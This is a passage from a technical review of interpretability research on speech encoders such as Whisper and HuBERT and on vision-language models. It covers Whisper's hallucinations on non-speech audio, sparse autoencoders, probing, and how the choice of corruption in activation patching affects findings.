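| Fine-tuning the same heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Steering ten features in the last encoder layer (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |

The error rates in the table are not comparable across the two studies. Wang and colleagues counted any text as an error, and over half of the clips produced only the word "so". Aparin and colleagues used Whisper's own speech filter instead of its text. They counted an error when

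p < 0.6 or l > −1

where p is the probability that Whisper gives to there being no speech, and l is the average log probability of the tokens it writes. Steering could change these numbers without making the transcript empty.

Wang and colleagues described their result as three of 20 heads causing over 75% of the errors. But each of the 32 decoder layers has its own 20 heads, and they fine-tuned heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, 96 heads in total. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 6 in one layer may have nothing in common with head 6 in the next. The effects of masking heads were also not additive, since masking heads 1 and 11 together left more errors than masking head 1 alone. The experiment shows that decoder self-attention contributes to the errors, but not that three specialized components produce them.

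To choose features, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from SAE activations whether a non-speech clip would pass the filter. They took the ten features with the largest weights in the classifier and changed each activation z to

z′ = z + α · s · m

where m is the feature's average activation, s is −1 for features associated with errors and +1 for features associated with their absence, and α was 5. If a feature has an average of 0.4 and a current activation of 1, the edit changes it to −1. An SAE's activations are normally zero or positive, so the edit does more than remove the feature.

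The cost was much higher in Chinese, where the character error rate on one dataset rose from 9.3% to 42.9%. The SAE had not learned from Chinese speech, and its reconstructions caused some of this damage even without steering. A low error rate on noise can also simply mean that the model has stopped working. Steering the first layer of Whisper small reduced errors on non-speech audio to 0.9% but raised the word error rate on clear speech to 124%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it includes extra words.)

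The two results are compatible because the encoder's output for noise may trigger decoder heads that promote text. Interrupting either stage would then prevent the error, so neither experiment identifies a single origin.

Glazer and colleagues found that a probe on the decoder's final token could distinguish speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28, even when Whisper had written words for both. This suggests that the decoder has enough information to stop transcribing non-speech. But Whisper has already written its transcript by the final token, so the probe may have detected the kind of text Whisper produces for non-speech.

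Zolkepli's training experiments show that a test also needs real speech. One version of Whisper, fine-tuned partly on non-speech audio, produced text for 16.7% of silent clips but recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for its base model. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, such as "thank you for watching", to the training data. This reduced the text produced for voice-free audio in 31 of 33 matched pairs of training runs and improved recovery of the spoken phrases in 32.

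Repetition seems to have a different cause. Whisper sometimes transcribes a word hundreds of times when the speaker said it ten times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that led to such loops and patched in activations from ordinary speech. Patching cross-attention in decoder layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching a single cross-attention head in layer 18 stopped 78%. Changes to self-attention and the MLPs had no measurable effect. This is strong evidence that cross-attention helps sustain the loops, although stopping a loop does not guarantee a correct transcript.

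### Speaker, phoneme and word information

Other speech encoders learn without transcripts. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT hide parts of a recording during training and learn to predict them from the rest. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) measured what each layer of wav2vec 2.0 contains by grouping its vectors into clusters C and comparing them with phoneme labels Y (a phoneme is a single speech sound):

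I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the phoneme, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. With four equally common phonemes, H(Y) is 2 bits. If each cluster narrows the choice to two equally likely phonemes, H(Y | C) is 1 bit, so the mutual information I is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Phoneme information peaked around layers 6 and 7 of the 12-layer model. The 24-layer model had two peaks, at layer 11 and around layers 18 and 19, while word information was about equally high from layers 12 to 18. These positions depend on the training task, according to *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022). In HuBERT, for example, phoneme probes remained accurate up to the last layer.

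*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) found that the layer where speaker information peaks varied considerably between models. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, a probe identified speakers less accurately than it did in an untrained network. Accuracy in untrained networks rose with depth, perhaps because later layers in effect average over more of the recording. Probe accuracy that rises with depth therefore doesn't prove that a model learned to represent speakers.

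In Whisper large-v3, probes for the speaker's gender were most accurate (94.6%) at encoder layer 25. Glazer and colleagues reported that accent probes peaked at 97.0% at layer 22, but their layer-by-layer results show 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, so this peak needs confirmation. *BrainWhisperer* (2026) cites earlier work in which the representations in Whisper's encoder shifted from phonemes to words in deeper layers. None of these results shows that the model uses the information at the layer where it peaks.

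### Sparse autoencoders for audio

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the layer's width, with about 50 active at each position.

The researchers trained SAEs from different random starting weights and counted a feature as stable if another SAE had a feature that was active on nearly the same inputs. The paper reports that over half were stable, but in HuBERT this was true only in the later layers, with 7% stable in layer 1, 48% in layer 7 and 70% in layer 10. Only 3% of the features in HuBERT's last layer had a match in Whisper, which is little support for universality between these models.

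Some features responded to laughter, whispering or the start of speech. To describe features automatically, the researchers joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second clips, captioned the clips and had a language model summarize the captions. This produced labels such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but a feature for the sound "ba" was labeled "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and other sounds, so it missed details of speech.

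Speech concepts were spread over many features. The researchers had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, to nearly erase recognition of the spoken letter "A". Recognition of other vowels persisted until they had removed over 27%, so the features for "A" were partly separate from those for other vowels. Removing a concept from a text SAE can take only tens of features.

*AudioSAE* also includes a steering experiment. Changing 100 features in Whisper small reduced false detections of speech from 37% to 11% on average, while the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength raised the word error rate to 98.4%. The false detection rates are again based on Whisper's no-speech probability, not the text it produced.

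The paper names only one earlier SAE study of music, by Singh and colleagues (2025), which looked for musical concepts. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to codecs, networks that compress sound, to steer a voice's apparent age, gender and accent. It trains the SAEs on individual moments instead of averages over whole recordings. Not every codec is suitable. *AudioSAE* leaves out its results for EnCodec because that codec's features were not sparse enough.

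### Language models that take in audio

Information in an audio encoder does not always reach the model's answer. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for a speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time, while a probe on the same encoder was right 94.6% of the time. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies a similar problem with prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. It uses SAEs and interventions to test whether a model can recover prosodic information that its answers leave out.

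*AudioLens* (2025) applies the logit lens to find where a model's activations favour words for properties of the sound. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) adds two controls in Qwen3-Omni. The first swaps the audio, which shows whether a word decoded from the activations comes from the sound or from the answer options in the question. The second uses clips that the model gets wrong when the sound is blanked out, and patches the original activations back in at the audio tokens to test whether they restore the right answer.

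As with images, information from audio may reach a language model's answer directly or through the prompt. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) uses attention knockout to block each route separately and reports that the routing depends on the task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) applies the same method to prompts that contain example recordings with their labels. Blocking attention to the labels usually reduced performance more than blocking attention to the recordings, which suggests that the models used the examples mainly to learn what kind of answer to give. The exception was transcription, which became much worse when the model could not attend to the example recordings.

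## What carries over from language models and what does not

Researchers developed activation patching and the logit lens largely on language models, and both are now common in work on images. Patching usually needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Such a pair is easy to write as text but hard to make from photographs, and the workaround researchers choose can change what they find.

### Swapping a word

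Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The right answers are "Paris" and "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run and measures how far the answer moves towards "Paris". If D is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", the effect is

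effect = ( D(patched) − D(Colosseum) ) / ( D(Eiffel) − D(Colosseum) )

If D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and −2 after patching, the effect is 2/8 = 0.25.

Both prompts are ordinary sentences with the same structure. The alternative is to add strong random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". This needs no second landmark, but the model was never trained on such embeddings.

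Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped words on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. When they patched five neighbouring MLPs at a time, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped words. Earlier researchers had used this kind of peak to argue that the model recalls facts in its early and middle MLPs. For different numbers of neighbouring MLPs, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The two methods also picked out different attention heads on another task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, but they did not call the results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

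### Corrupting an image

Images have no equivalent of swapping one word in a text prompt. Turning a puppy into a goat changes the outline, the fur, the shadow and the part of the grass that the animal hides. The image encoder's attention then spreads these changes to other patches, so the model's activations on the two images also differ in patches away from the animal.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, tested LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP, a VLM whose text attends to the image through separate cross-attention layers. They used pairs of existing photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass". The middle MLPs had large effects with these pairs, but only the last MLPs did with noise. For BLIP, the researchers also used an image generator to change one element of a photograph, and the results resembled those from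 the pairs.

Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the pairs of photographs partly because middle layers are also important in language models. This is a weak reason when the question is whether the two kinds of model work alike. In GPT-2 XL, moreover, noise produced the clear peak, so noise does not distort results in one consistent direction. A better reason to trust the pairs is that both photographs are natural inputs and each has its own right answer.

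The pairs are still far from minimal because the backgrounds differ too, so some of the patching effect could come from the background. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this matters little because vision transformers recognize objects in any context, citing *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023). But that study found that removing the background patches lowered the share of object patches that decoded to the right class from 72% to 45%.

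Masking covers the object with a plain colour, which confines the change to one part of the image. However, the mask adds an outline of its own, and the masked image has no correct answer of its own to compare with the original's. Golovanevsky and colleagues rejected both masking and noise because they create unnatural images.

Reversing left and right is a cleaner edit in images than in text. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, mirrored photographs for questions about left and right. Mirroring reverses the answer but keeps every object and texture.

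### A different corruption, a different route

Salazar and colleagues also showed how much the choice of corruption can matter. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two images and copied the question tokens' activations at every layer from one run into the other, so that the visual tokens supported one answer and the question tokens the other. In a second experiment, they replaced the image with noise and inserted question-token activations from a run with the real image. In a third, they blocked attention from the last position to the visual tokens.

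| Task and images | Matched pairs: answers that followed the question tokens | Noise image: accuracy | Blocked attention: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, drawn shapes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Naming an object, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 |
| Relation of two objects, drawn shapes | 98.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Relation of two objects, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 |
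| Position of one object, drawn shapes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Position of one object, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 |

The matched pairs suggest that the model normally takes an object's identity directly from the visual tokens and can use the question's tokens as a backup. Someone who used only noise or blocked attention would conclude instead that the model names objects through the question's tokens. This may explain part of the disagreement between Neo's and Zhang's attention experiments on LLaVA. Naming an object also relied more on the question's tokens when Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, as many of Zhang's questions did.

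The matched pairs show which source prevails when the two conflict, but the other source might still contribute when both agree. The noise results overstate the model's accuracy, because they compare only the listed answers. For the position of drawn shapes, the model favoured words outside the list, such as "center".

Some researchers still use noise, including Liu and colleagues in their work on hallucination circuits. Some of the components they found could belong to a backup route, although scaling the components down on ordinary images did reduce errors.

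### Reading a vision transformer in class space

The logit lens needs no corrupted input. In a language model, every position predicts the next word during training, so the output layer has a meaning everywhere. In most classifying ViTs, training applies the output layer only to the final class token. Vilas and colleagues tested whether it can also decode the patch tokens into scores for the classes, or "class space". They measured how well a token identifies the right class with

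r = 1 − k/C

where C is the number of classes and k is the number that score higher than the right one. With 1,000 classes, a token that ranks the right class third has r = 1 − 2/1,000 = 0.998.

Average r rose from layer to layer in all seven ViTs. After the last layer, the right class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens in a 12-layer model with 32-pixel patches and 72.6% in a 24-layer model with smaller patches. The lowest share, 52.1%, came from a model that classifies images using the average of their patch tokens. Such a model can spread the evidence for a class over many patches, so the class need not be identifiable from any single patch.

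These results do not show where the object is. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, the share in the 12-layer model fell from 60.7% to 0.12%. After they removed every patch that showed the object, 38.7% of the background patches still decoded to the right class, down from 56.2%. A patch of grass can decode to "zebra" because it received information from the zebra's patches, or because the model associates grassland with zebras.

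Linear probes decoded the class more accurately in some inner layers, but their scores did not predict which patches the model needed, while scores based on class space did. The comparison isn't quite even, because the class-space scores also used gradients to estimate each patch's effect on the class token.

Many language models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so researchers can describe in words both what an MLP neuron responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. A ViT instead takes in pixels and produces classes, so researchers can use classes to describe what a neuron adds, but not what it responds to.

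Some models, such as DINOv2, have no output layer suitable for the lens. The lens can also fail in a model that produces words. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) applied it to a language model that takes graphs as input, and the words decoded from the graph tokens did not change from layer to layer. Visual tokens in LLaVA do become more readable in later layers, so a lens that works on one kind of input is not guaranteed to work on another.

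### Shared units and model size

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in several convolutional networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes an automatic search for matching units across eight vision models, including classifiers, CLIP and three image generators. The method gives two models the same images and calculates the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other, over all images and positions. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit with activations of 1, 2 and 3 perfectly matches one with activations of 10, 20 and 30. A pair counts only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. A search typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, faces and the colour red.

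Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for matching MLP neurons in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and, separately, in vision models with up to 5 billion. They accepted only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons, R, grew with the total number of neurons, N, as

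R = c · Nᵅ

where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both kinds of model. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent growth.

Dravid and colleagues also report that the neurons shared across networks become more selective in larger models, while a growing population of other neurons remains less selective. They attribute this to limited capacity. In their account, the most useful features get their own neurons, which are likely to recur in other networks. The remaining features share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. Larger models have more dedicated neurons, but the number of mixed neurons grows faster.

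People in the two-photograph tests found units in larger vision models no easier to understand. This could be because clear units make up a smaller share of a larger model, even if there are more of them. Most individual neurons in large language models are also hard to interpret, so size seems to have a similar effect in both kinds of model.

The similar exponents are striking because the comparisons were so different. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between language models, and between image encoders and image generators, but not across text and images. A correlation shows only that two neurons respond alike, whereas *Zoom In* called for evidence that the same weights produce the response.

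This search would miss features that do not align with neurons. One could instead look for shared directions with a universal SAE, which learns one dictionary for several models at once. Separate dictionaries for each model can give much less evidence of shared features, and those for HuBERT and Whisper had few matches.

### Active features per token

SAEs for images often need many more active features than SAEs for text. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, give a range of 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with more than 500 per patch for a small CLIP model. They suggest four possible reasons:

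- Images may contain denser information than text.
- Each patch covers a large part of the image.
- The class token and the patch tokens may need different numbers of features.
- Researchers designed the training methods for language.

The effect of patch size can be estimated by counting features per input instead of per token. The CLIP model has about 50 tokens per image, so 500 features per token make 25,000 per image. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once, which gives between about 12,000 and 76,000 features for a full window. The CLIP total falls within that range, so the difference disappears on this count, but a full window of text is not obviously equivalent to one photograph.

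Joseph and colleagues released their SAEs with measurements for every layer, so the claim can be checked. The number of active features depends heavily on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. In one layer, 89 active features per patch explained 72% of the variance. In the next, 829 explained 99%. For the class token, 64 features explained 84 to 96%, depending on the layer, though SAEs of this type still contained polysemantic features. The figure of 500 is therefore not a fixed property of images. A fair comparison between text and images would require SAEs trained in the same way and measured at the same reconstruction error.

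### Whether circuits are local

The standard example of a local circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this answer to a small set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, some of which copy the name they attend to. Even this circuit is hard to recover automatically. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and measured the difference in scores, they found only one of the three main copying heads, however they corrupted the input.

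Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for attention heads in VLMs that had large effects in all their tasks, whether they had corrupted the image or the text. They found seven in LLaVA and three in BLIP, although only one of the BLIP heads mattered for both kinds of corruption. That head attended to the patches that matched a word. The LLaVA heads mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise received a lot of it. Finding only a few heads does not prove that a circuit is local, because the researchers selected heads with effects more than two standard deviations above the average, and few heads can exceed that threshold.

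Comparing text and image circuits within the same models is more informative. Nikankin and colleagues did this in three VLMs and found that each circuit contained only a small share of the model's components.

Backup routes make any such count uncertain. When researchers remove important heads from a language model, other heads usually compensate only partly. Salazar and colleagues describe stronger compensation in VLMs, where blocking the direct route hardly changed accuracy. However, their model answered nearly all the object questions correctly before the intervention, so losing information might not have caused many errors.

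### Data, architecture and research effort

Image data does not allow a clean swap because pixels vary continuously and there is no list of visual words from which to choose a replacement. Images do have the advantage of spatial symmetry, which reduced the work of understanding the curve circuits and allows controlled pairs to be made by mirroring. Data can also change a model's behaviour even when the architecture is fixed. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B located drawn shapes directly from the visual tokens but used the question's tokens for photographs.

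Other differences come from the model's architecture and training. Attention in a ViT runs in every direction, so a corrupted patch can affect every patch within one layer, whereas a corrupted word in a typical language model can affect only later positions. The logit lens is hard to apply to patches because of the training task.

Some of the remaining differences may come from unequal research effort. Joseph and colleagues attribute slower progress in vision partly to a lack of tools and published SAEs. Unequal effort could most clearly matter for the number of active features, because nobody has yet separated the effect of images from that of training methods borrowed from language.

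### The dispute over priority and transfer

Joseph and colleagues argue that vision needs specialized tools. One objection is that methods that are sound for language should extend to other inputs. On this view, researchers should first show that mechanistic interpretability can solve a practical problem in at least one field, then check whether images add new obstacles.

The evidence partly supports the objection. Patching and the logit lens use the same mathematics in both fields, but applying them to images without new controls can lead to wrong conclusions, as the noise experiments on object naming show. Images are also worth studying because people have ready-made names for much of what language models process, and may overlook features that don't fit those names. High-low frequency detectors had no name until researchers found them in the vision model InceptionV1.

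Agarwal goes further and argues that circuit methods do not yet transfer to multimodal models, for three reasons. The encoders for different inputs have different architectures, so they share no units. The layers that combine the inputs mix them so thoroughly that changing one has unpredictable effects. And the influence of one input on another is too widely distributed to form circuits.

Liu and colleagues wrote a separate adapter for each of four model families, so differences in architecture seem to be more a practical inconvenience than a barrier. The claim that effects are unpredictable is hard to reconcile with the position experiment on Qwen2-VL, where swapping two position codes changed the answer as predicted. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues reported are evidence against the third reason, although backup routes mean that a model's behaviour need not depend on any one circuit.

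Agarwal also doubts that current SAEs can represent what two kinds of input have in common. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a counterexample, since it responded to both text and photographs.

His objection is more convincing for tasks in which both inputs contain evidence. He describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. Separate heat maps might highlight the lungs in the X-ray and the word "cough" in the notes, even if the model had not used the X-ray. In most of the VLM experiments, the image contained the answer and the text was only a question. A circuit for answering such a question does not show how a model would weigh an X-ray against notes that point to a different diagnosis.
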